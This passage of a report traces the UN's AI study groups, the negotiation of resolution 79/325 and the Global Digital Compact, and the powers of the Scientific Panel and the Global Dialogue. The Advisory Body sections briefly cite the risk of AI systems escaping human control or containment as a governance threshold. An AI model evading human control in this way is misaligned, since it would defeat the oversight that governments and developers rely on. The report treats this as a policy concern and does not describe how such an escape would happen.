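# The United Nations' AI study groups and whether they can become an international forum on AI governance

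## What are UN study groups and forums, and why do states want one for AI?

The United Nations (UN) has convened expert groups on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, and in 2025 its member states created two standing bodies for it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or Scientific Panel, is a study group of 40 experts who examine the evidence and report on it but have no power to make decisions. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or Global Dialogue, is a forum that meets yearly, where all 193 member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and could in time agree on common action. Neither body can make law, which is normal for the UN because of the limits on what its main organs may do.

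### What the UN can and cannot do

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to discuss almost any international question, start studies, make recommendations and set up subsidiary bodies. Budget decisions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, while most other questions need a simple majority. However, according to the United Nations' official guide, *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, states negotiate proposals informally beforehand and adopt most resolutions by consensus, which means that no state objects and nobody votes.

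A General Assembly resolution addressed to states is only a recommendation. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, describes resolutions as strong statements of international opinion that have no legal force, except for the Assembly's decision on the UN's own budget. The Assembly can therefore create a panel, give UN staff tasks and make members pay, but it cannot oblige the United States, China or any company to test an AI model or hold one back. A few lawyers would qualify this. Blaine Sloan argued that a recommendation can become binding through practice, but the Assembly has passed resolutions on AI only since March 2024, which is too recent for that to have happened. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

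The Secretary-General runs the secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and can commission advice, publish proposals and press governments to act, but cannot commit a government to anything. On 26 October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI to advise him (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). It went on to propose a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, but a mandate from all member states had to come from the General Assembly. The Assembly gave them one by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), better known as resolution 79/325, without a vote.

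The secretariat organises meetings, supports the experts and handles documents. For the two AI bodies, the Assembly asked for this help "within existing resources" and invited donations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University policy brief (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), points out that the Global Dialogue therefore depends on voluntary contributions and on whatever existing UN offices can spare.

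These limits largely explain why so many subjects at the UN begin with a study group. A study costs little and commits nobody. States that disagree about an issue can still agree to study it, which matters a lot where a single objection can block consensus. A study also suits governments that want no rules at all, since they can support the process and put off the decision. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), an interim report by the UN AI Advisory Body, roughly estimates that it would take 6 to 12 months to set up scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for standard-setting, and more than 36 months for enforcement or verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement).

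### Four kinds of body

UN study groups and forums differ mainly in who picks the people and whether governments have to agree with the result.

| Kind of body | Who takes part | For whom they speak | How they settle a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body of the Secretary-General | Experts whom the Secretary-General picks | Themselves | Broad agreement among the members; states have no say |
| Group of governmental experts | Experts whom a limited number of states name | Their governments | Normally consensus, so one member can block a report |
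| Independent scientific panel | Specialists in the field; for AI, the Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them | Themselves | Broad agreement among the members, who can also record where science disagrees |
| Open forum of states | Any member state, often with companies and civil society | Mostly their governments | Anything from a chair's summary to a negotiated agreement |

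An advisory body can report quickly because governments don't have to approve what it writes, but this also leaves them free to ignore it. The one on AI published its interim report eight weeks after Guterres appointed it. A group of governmental experts, a format the General Assembly has used for the conduct of states in cyberspace, works more slowly and sometimes produces no report. When it does produce one, the governments in the group have already accepted the wording, but other states have not. To include those states, the UN can use an open-ended working group, which any member state may join and which can negotiate a text.

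The Global Dialogue is looser than that. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a format without negotiations, and its two chairs, both diplomats, write the summary that is its formal product. Its connection to the Scientific Panel matters more than its own powers. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), compared the intended pairing to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the UN climate conference, where states negotiate.

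### Which AI risks cross borders

A national parliament can deal with many AI risks, such as an employer's software discriminating against applicants or a police force misusing face recognition. The Advisory Body's interim report focused its international concerns on AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, attacks on critical infrastructure, automated disinformation that damages markets and public institutions, and the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. It also listed autonomous weapons, but resolution 79/325 confines the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so neither can address much of what rival powers fear from one another.

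Software security shows why one state cannot manage AI alone. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, have become very good at finding flaws in programs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a case in its preliminary report. In April 2026, AI developers joined large technology and financial institutions to search widely used software for weaknesses, and within a few weeks the models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. Automated tools had run the flawed code five million times without detecting the problem. The Firefox browser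 received 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Such a search can help a defender repair a flaw or an attacker exploit it. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on this software but has no AI developer of its own can ban the model at home, but the ban won't stop an attacker abroad from using it. Nor can the country decide who gets access first or make a foreign company share the list of flaws. In April the developers decided who got access first, and they chose selected partners. The developer's home state has more leverage, but only over its own companies. And if anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them.

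The quick response in April came from companies, though. A forum of states would be unlikely to have found the flaws sooner, but it could decide who is told about a flaw and when, and give countries outside the group of partners a way to take part.

### What states could gain from coordinating

Shared facts are the easiest benefit for a forum to provide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to give them, and that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. One competent assessment that everyone can read costs far less than separate assessments by all 193 UN member states.

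Comparable tests would come next, so that regulators in Nairobi could interpret a result from Seoul. Developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with no standard evaluation and no outside check. More standards alone will not fix this. The Advisory Body's final report counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but there were still no agreed definitions of words as basic as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

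Incident reports work as warnings if they are shared. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of incidents. The Advisory Body wanted states to go further and voluntarily tell each other about incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

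Common limits on what developers may build or release are much harder to achieve than common tests or reporting forms. Once states have agreed on a test or a form, few of them gain by using a different one, much as no driver gains by choosing the other side of the road. But a state that keeps to a limit gives something up, and it may profit by breaking the limit. Every state might want all states to hold back, yet each might still do best if only the others did. Camelli and de Mooij call AI safety as a whole a collective-action challenge, a label that fits limits much better than it fits tests or incident reports. A good text may be enough for a common test, while a limit also needs verification and a penalty for cheating.

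### Why states go to the UN for it

AI's risks are one reason governments want a UN forum, but for many of them a say in the rules probably matters more. The UN AI Advisory Body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 African states, had joined none. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that many governments feel others wrote the rules on international tax and debt, and have found those rules painful to correct. They see the UN as a precaution against the same thing happening with AI.

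States also want practical help. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Anyone who wants the Global Dialogue to coordinate states on AI risks has to take into account that governments' first request is for capacity-building.

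Sources disagree about whether the UN is the right host. In UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, the UN's news service expected the Global Dialogue to become the world's principal venue for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had argued that the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too complicated for any one global body, and that overlapping institutions were more likely. The Advisory Body called the need for global governance "irrefutable", but the UN Secretary-General had appointed it, and even it did not want the UN to be the sole arbiter. The argument for including every country seems strongest for shared facts and incident warnings, which all countries can use. It is weaker for limits on frontier AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so limits would cover most of these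 models if those two governments agreed to them, but very few otherwise.

### A scale for judging growth

Five steps lead from a study group to a body that can hold states to their word.

1. **Shared evidence.** Experts whom governments regard as competent publish regular assessments.
2. **Regular discussion.** States meet on a fixed schedule to talk about the subject.
3. **Common standards or commitments.** States adopt the same tests, definitions or promises, whether or not these bind them in law.
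4. **Monitoring.** Someone other than the state or company concerned checks whether it does as it promised.
5. **Consequences for breach.** Breaking a commitment costs something, from public criticism to the loss of trade or technology.

Part of the order is logically necessary, and part is habit. A commitment must exist before anyone can monitor it, and someone must notice a breach before anyone can respond to it. Evidence and discussion usually come before commitments, but states can make commitments without waiting for a study.

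The Advisory Body's interim report contained a longer list, with seven functions for international AI governance in rising order of "hardness", which roughly means how strong an institution each one needs. Most of them fit somewhere on the five-step scale. The times are the Advisory Body's estimates of how long it would take to set up the work under each heading.

| Function in the interim report | Place on the five-step scale | Time to set up |
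|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the direction and implications of AI | Shared evidence | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules work together, within a framework that the UN endorses | Regular discussion, then common commitments | 6–24 months |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk frameworks | Common standards | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help countries develop and use AI | None | 12–24 months |
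| 5. Cooperate on talent, computing power and data | None | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Monitoring, in part | Over 36 months |
| 7. Ensure compliance and accountability | Commitments, monitoring and consequences | From 24 to over 36 months |

Helping countries to use AI and pooling computing power don't belong on the scale because they spread benefits and restrain nobody. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of scholars' proposals, likewise treats joint research and the distribution of benefits as separate models from the enforcement of standards. Governments asked for capacity-building first, so the UN could do a great deal for its members without moving up the scale. The sixth function also fits the scale only loosely, because much of it means watching for dangers in the world, whereas monitoring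 on the scale means checking on somebody who has made a promise.

The Advisory Body's estimate of 6 to 12 months was accurate if counted from resolution 79/325, when states decided to begin. The United Nations (2026) released the Scientific Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the resolution. The report came thirty months after the Advisory Body's interim report, but most of that time passed before the resolution.

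As of December 2026, the UN's AI bodies are still on the lowest two steps: they have produced a preliminary first set of shared evidence and held one round of discussion, in Geneva in July. They have no common standards or commitments, so there is nothing to monitor or enforce. The next chance to move towards them is the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, whose co-chairs must consult states on "common understandings" about priorities.

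## What did the UN's earlier AI study groups achieve?

The Scientific Panel exists because an earlier study group, the Advisory Body of 2023 to 2024, recommended it, as Guterres told the Panel's members at their first meeting in March 2026 (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Advisory Body followed a panel on digital technology in general and a group of experts on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

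### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, 2018–2019

Guterres set up this panel on 12 July 2018, according to IISD (2019), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity under two chairs from business and philanthropy, Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Guterres asked the panel how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology, and what kind of institutions they would need to do so.

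*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, makes eleven recommendations, only one of them mainly about AI. The panel wanted people to be able to explain an AI system's decisions and answer for its use, and it wanted audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards. It also opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Audits would be a form of monitoring, the fourth step on the five-step scale. UN member states have since agreed to less than the panel asked for.

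The members were less definite about institutions. They described three possible designs for global digital cooperation, including a stronger Internet Governance Forum (an existing UN meeting on internet policy), and left the choice to further consultation. They also proposed a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. States adopted nothing like it that year, but the Global Digital Compact of 2024 is probably best understood as its successor.

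### The 2020 roadmap and the advisory body that took 40 months

Guterres responded to the panel's proposals in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), after more than 100 governments and organisations had commented on them. He found three problems with international work on AI. Developing countries were mostly missing from the main forums. Nothing connected the more than 160 sets of AI principles that governments and organisations had written. And public officials lacked the expertise to oversee the technology.

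In response, the UN Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI, with seats for member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It was meant to advise him and to serve partly as a forum, where these parties could compare practices and discuss standards and compliance.

Guterres published the roadmap in June 2020 and appointed the Advisory Body in October 2023. Much of the delay probably came from trouble over his planned technology envoy, whose office later ran the Advisory Body's secretariat. *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?*, by the civil society group GPD, recounts how the UN suspended the first envoy almost immediately over allegations of misconduct, investigated for a year and then had to start a new search. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, took up the post in June 2022, according to the OECD's speaker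 profile, *Amandeep Gill*.

The vacancy can't explain the 16 months after that. The UN had no regular budget for the new body and needed outside donors. The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, an early page about the plan, includes an appeal for support. Demand for the body also grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Heads of government took up AI governance, and a proposal that had waited two years became urgent.

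The 2020 plan gave seats to states and companies, but the 2023 body was made up of individuals who spoke for themselves, so no government had any stake in its proposals.

### UNESCO's expert group and the 2021 Recommendation

While the advisory body was on hold, UNESCO produced a global standard on AI ethics. UNESCO's director-general named 24 experts in March 2020 to draft it, and they wrote a first version within months. Governments negotiated over the text in 2021, and UNESCO's member states adopted it that November as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the South African philosopher who chaired the experts, later sat on the Advisory Body.

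The UNESCO Recommendation was produced differently from the other groups' work. Experts drafted it, but states amended it and adopted it as their own. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the United Nations University, notes that all UNESCO member states signed up and that observers have hailed the Recommendation as the first global effort to set norms for AI. The Recommendation sets out values and principles and applies them to areas such as data, health and education. One clause, unusually blunt for a UN text, states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

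The United States, home to most leading AI developers, took no part in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation because it was not a member at the time. It had left at the end of 2018 and did not return until July 2023. In July 2025 it gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The Recommendation does not bind states, and much of the follow-up relies on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments can use to examine their own laws, institutions and skills. The UN AI Advisory Body called the methodology a key tool for putting the Recommendation into practice. Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, and in May 2024 its government presented a revised national AI policy and a draft AI law.

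It is hard to say how much of this activity UNESCO caused. Chile's draft law sorts AI uses by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does, and the EU's example might have been enough to prompt it. Readiness assessments also measure preparation, so a government could complete and publish one while still running a surveillance system that the Recommendation rejects. Nearly three years after UNESCO's members adopted the text, the Advisory Body found that compliance with AI norms in general still often depended on goodwill. The evidence that governments assessed their readiness and wrote policies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any of them gave up a use of AI because of the Recommendation.

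### The Advisory Body of 2023–2024

Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. States and anyone who answered a public call could nominate candidates. People from the leading companies and from both leading AI powers, the United States and China, helped to write the proposals. The chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's minister of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; two Chinese academics, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan; and critics of the industry such as Abeba Birhane.

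Its terms of reference called for a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. But under the same terms, members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and fully respect the "prerogatives" of UN bodies, nations, regions and industry. This left little room for an institution with power over any of them.

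The interim report of December 2023 listed the functions international governance would have to perform and left the choice of institutions for later. By its own count, the Advisory Body then held 18 expert sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 participants, received over 250 written submissions and held more than 40 meetings with governments and other groups. Its members or staff visited China, Silicon Valley, Brussels and Paris in April 2024 alone.

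The Advisory Body's consultations were impressively large but often drew on its own circle. A survey on AI risks in May 2024 drew 348 experts from 68 countries. The organisers invited people from their own networks and then sought referrals, particularly in regions that AI debates often neglect. Half of the respondents still came from the UN's group of Western countries. Overall, 72 respondents were from the United States and only 14 from China. *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (Royal Society, 2024) records that the Advisory Body also co-hosted a meeting in London in February 2024, where experts tested four of the interim report's functions, and that one of its members chaired the event.

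Outside comments led to some changes in the final report. Respondents to the interim report complained that it covered too little about how companies obtain and use training data, and the final report includes a recommendation on that subject.

A bigger change came between March and September 2024. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, describes a 25 March presentation to member states in which the Advisory Body outlined a scientific panel reporting every six months, a high-level group meeting yearly on AI governance, and a global fund starting with $10 billion. In the final report, the panel's main assessment was annual, with shorter reports in between. The report gave no figure for the fund, but one passage described what "a relatively modest fund" could do.

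In April, meanwhile, American diplomats had told other governments in a confidential paper that Lynch saw that any new panels, funds or mechanisms would be premature. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and wanted existing agencies to do the work instead. China, by contrast, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The American paper may well have encouraged the Advisory Body to scale back its proposals, but any experienced diplomat who had heard the $10 billion figure would have advised the same.

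### Why it did not recommend an agency

In 2023, Guterres had raised the idea of an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Advisory Body decided not to recommend one, at least for now, and explained why.

Some of the advisory body's reasons were political. After its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year, and it acknowledged the UN's shortcomings. One small office serving several light bodies would cost less than supporting each separately. Gill had similarly said in Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency* that states would have to align their policies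 and interests before a watchdog could form.

Other reasons came from the technology. Nuclear power depends on particular materials and processes, so inspectors know what to look for. States control much of the equipment, and weapons programmes are expensive and hard to hide. AI is a loose term for many techniques, private companies own much of the most powerful equipment, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither costly nor hard to hide. It also found aviation and shipping imperfect models, because regulators in those fields can separate civilian from military uses fairly easily.

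The technical argument seems weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than software. An agency that dealt only with frontier models would have a narrower task than the one the Advisory Body considered. The political argument was harder to answer in 2024, when the United States opposed even a panel.

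The Advisory Body did name developments that might justify a change of mind: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". But it also warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. These two positions are in tension. A threshold helps only if somebody has the job of announcing that the world has crossed it, and the Advisory Body offered only a "watching brief", in which experts would follow developments and the scientific panel could commission research. Member states would still decide whether to begin formal talks.

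Some of those states reopened the question two years later. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists 18 other countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the call, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China is on that list.

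### What states kept of it in the Global Digital Compact

States took up the proposals in the Global Digital Compact negotiations, which Sweden and Zambia led. The first negotiating text, or zero draft, of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 1 April, a week after the Advisory Body's presentation, and closely resembles the proposals. Both include a scientific panel that reports every six months and gives early warning of risks. The draft also includes a fund, but its target is $100 million, a hundredth of the original figure.

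Many states were wary in early consultations. They preferred to strengthen existing bodies, and they asked what a fund would add and who would pay for it, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. Some UN agencies were wary too. Diplomats told Lynch that UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and technical standards, felt they were already doing what the technology envoy proposed.

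Changes to the heading of the AI chapter give some idea of how the negotiations went. In April it read "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) records that by 15 May the aim was to "enhance international governance" of these technologies. The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, still had "emerging technologies" in the heading. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, removed the phrase. Negotiators circulated this version under a "silence procedure", in which the text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. Under the July heading, the UN would only improve how others governed AI, rather than govern emerging technologies itself.

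The commitments changed in the same direction before world leaders adopted the Compact in September 2024.

| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Important" |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, gives early warning, supports common definitions and test methods | Assesses impacts, risks and opportunities; no fixed interval and no early-warning duty |
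| Global dialogue | Yearly, with experts from government AI safety institutes; promotes safety standards | Open to governments and all relevant stakeholders, alongside existing UN meetings |
| UNESCO Recommendation | States "commit to adhere" to it | States take it into account |
| Global fund | $100 million target for a 2025 launch | The Secretary-General develops options for voluntary funding |
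| Office in the secretariat | An office for digital and emerging technology | Kept, built on the technology envoy's office |

The line on UNESCO is the most revealing because states declined to use stronger wording about a Recommendation they had already adopted in 2021. A promise to adhere to it should have committed them to nothing new.

The Compact's language on common safety standards also weakened between drafts. The zero draft aimed at "harmonization" of norms, safety standards and risk management. The final text, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, aims for countries' approaches to be interoperable and compatible, which lets each country keep its own rules. It also omits the Advisory Body's proposal that states should tell each other about serious AI incidents.

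The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, reports complaints that each revision made the Compact vaguer for the sake of consensus. On AI, the complaint is largely fair. But the panel and the dialogue stayed in the text, and the United States, which had called any new body premature in April, accepted both in September, probably in part because of the looser wording.

### What had become of the recommendations by December 2026

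The Advisory Body published its final report only days before leaders adopted the Compact, so the report itself can hardly have shaped the deal. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) says the seven recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact, but that is accurate only for the ideas the Advisory Body had put to states in March.

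| Recommendation, September 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Created in August 2025; preliminary report in July 2026 and a first thematic brief in September |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Created in August 2025 as a yearly meeting; first held in July 2026 |
| 3. AI standards exchange, to register standards, debate them and find gaps | Partly carried out: ITU and two other standards organisations opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025 |
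| 4. Capacity development network | Running, with 27 centres in five regions |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Proposed by Guterres, but still only a proposal in late November 2026 |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Overtaken by a broader process: a UN working group on data governance in general, which the Compact requested |
| 7. AI office in the secretariat | Replaced by an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with a wider remit |

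The network is recent. In July 2026, Guterres said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for it (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The figure of 27 comes from WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), a news agency report from late November. We can learn little from a list of centres about how many officials they have trained or how much computing power they share.

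States moved fastest on bodies that meet and report. The office was also easy to create because it could grow out of an existing one. They have made the least progress on the fund, which needs large sums of new money.

### Texts, institutions and conduct

The groups did well at producing texts, but the texts repeat one another. Between 2019 and 2024, the groups produced or prompted two major expert reports, a roadmap, a UNESCO Recommendation and the AI chapter of the Compact. In 2024, the Advisory Body found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation close to those Guterres had described in the 2020 roadmap, which four years of principles and meetings had not closed.

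The record on institutions is better, although it is difficult to say who deserves the credit. Gill helped to lead the secretariat of the 2018 to 2019 panel, became technology envoy, sat on the Advisory Body, led the UN's work on the Compact and now coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat. The same proposals may have recurred because successive experts found them convincing, or because the same office kept putting them forward. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Lynch in 2024 that he saw an attempt to concentrate governance in the Secretary-General's office. Even if he was right, the study groups helped the office by letting it present its plans as the view of independent people from dozens of countries, including employees of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

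The Advisory Body gave negotiators a concrete design for the panel and the dialogue when they needed one, and the six-monthly reports and early warnings in the zero draft are good evidence that they used it. The panel and the dialogue might have been created anyway, since developing countries wanted a say and China favoured a UN channel.

The groups have the least to show on the hardest test, which is whether governments and companies changed their conduct. Governments have changed how they take part. States that belonged to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN could attend the first Global Dialogue, and more than 20 states have offered centres to the network. Chile and others have examined their own readiness for AI. But it is difficult to identify any model that a frontier AI company tested differently, delayed or withheld because of these groups. In July 2026, Guterres was still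 asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them, seven years after his first panel called for audits and certification.

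## How were the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue set up, and what may they do?

The Global Digital Compact committed states to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but it left open who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what the dialogue would produce. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the negotiations on these points as co-facilitators. They held the first consultation in January 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting text as resolution 79/325 in August.

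### Six drafts in five months

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised what the co-facilitators had heard. It outlined a panel that could look ahead for new developments, give early warnings and start research into gaps in countries' capacity. The later resolution left out all three tasks.

The zero draft followed on 19 March. States went through it five times, and through the first revision three times, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarized the two versions in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The summaries show that the versions had little in common. Negotiators kept changing their minds about who should choose the experts,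 how often states should meet them, and what should come out of the Global Dialogue.

| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the experts | States' regular contact with the panel | What comes out of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Only at the Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20; states elect half of it and the Secretary-General appoints half | A "Plenary on AI", twice a year | Summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
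| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40, considering states' nominations; the Assembly appoints them | One Assembly session a year | Summary, and a chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members of one nationality | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | Summary, and a separate resolution on AI governance |
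| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with no mention of states' nominations and a limit by affiliation instead of nationality | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | Summary, and a negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | The Secretary-General proposes a list, considering states' nominations; the Assembly appoints; at most two members of one nationality or affiliation | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | Summary, and consultations on "common understandings" |

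In *Letter from the co-facilitators*, Chan Valverde (2025) called the fourth revision the final draft. She and Gómez Hernández put it under a silence procedure on 17 July, giving governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one presumably did, because a copy of the UN's document list in the blog post *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the adopted text differs from the fourth revision on nominations, nationality and the outcome of the Dialogue.

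### How much say governments should have

The hardest dispute was over how far governments should steer the scientists. The Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, wanted the panel to be structured like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered on 19 February, proposes a plenary of government representatives, a leading bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists. The bloc's next *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), from 14 March, "strongly rejects" the selection committee the co-facilitators had suggested, because states would elect the bureau themselves. The G77 argued that the panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, so governments should have a defined role in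 it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. He says his own side requested a "tenuous link" for administrative guidance and a bigger role in nominating experts. That is much milder than a plenary and an elected bureau, so either the bloc softened its position during the talks or he understates what it asked for.

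The IPCC's slowness was a good reason not to copy it for AI. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and an assessment takes six or seven years. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, takes about three. If an AI panel took that long, the systems it described would be out of use by the time it reported.

The zero draft tried to satisfy both sides with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel's work and oversee everything it published. The General Assembly would elect a less powerful committee of 40 advisers, with equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups, to contribute to that work. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies, praised the idea of a small group in charge as agile enough to keep up with the technology (ICC, 2025).

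In May the co-facilitators merged the committees into one panel of 40 and moved much closer to the G77's position. States would meet twice a year in a Plenary on AI to discuss and comment on the panel's work, and they would elect half of the committee that appointed the panel's members. The plenary would not have approved reports, so the complaint that the IPCC is slow doesn't really apply to it. The remaining objection was that it would give governments a permanent place to pressure the experts.

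The second revision removed both the plenary and the appointment committee, and few outside the richer states liked it. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a civil society commentary from Global Partners Digital, calls the revision a "clear regression" because it left too much of the selection to governments and too little room for other groups. The G77 and China, who wanted governments to have more control, also told the other negotiators that they could not support it.

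The changes between the second and third revisions of the UN General Assembly's draft suggest what it took to bring the G77 back. In the second revision, the Dialogue's agenda item on capacity was just two words, "capacity gaps". In the third, less than three weeks later, it was about forty words long and covered access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. Negotiators also added a separate paragraph on capacity-building, made open-source software and open AI models a subject for the Dialogue, and gave states a second yearly session with the panel.

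The final compromise favoured the richer states on structure. The Panel has no plenary or elected bureau, and its experts' reports don't need anyone's approval. Developing countries got regional balance, a limit on members from any one country, consideration for their nominations, and the Assembly's right to appoint members. The Panel's twice-yearly session with the Assembly is probably a reduced version of the plenary they wanted.

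### What the Dialogue should produce

Developing countries also wanted the Dialogue to produce more than a summary. In its February statement, the G77 asked for policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks, as well as a separate track for governments to discuss regulation and voluntary commitments. In March the bloc rejected any plan to combine the Dialogue with existing meetings, because it did not want the Dialogue to become a coordinating committee for them.

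Business and civil society groups both opposed having the Dialogue negotiate its outcomes. The International Chamber of Commerce feared that delegates would spend their time on wording instead of sharing experience, and Global Partners Digital feared that governments would write the result alone. These objections have some merit, since negotiating a text takes time and diplomats usually do it without companies or campaigners in the room. But without a negotiated text, the Dialogue can't show what states agree on.

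Successive drafts proposed a declaration, then a chapter in a later review, then a resolution, then a declaration again. States finally chose "consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will lead. The result will be an "input" to the review of the Global Digital Compact. States could satisfy that wording with a page of general principles or with a detailed list of shared tests and reporting duties.

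### Consensus in August 2025

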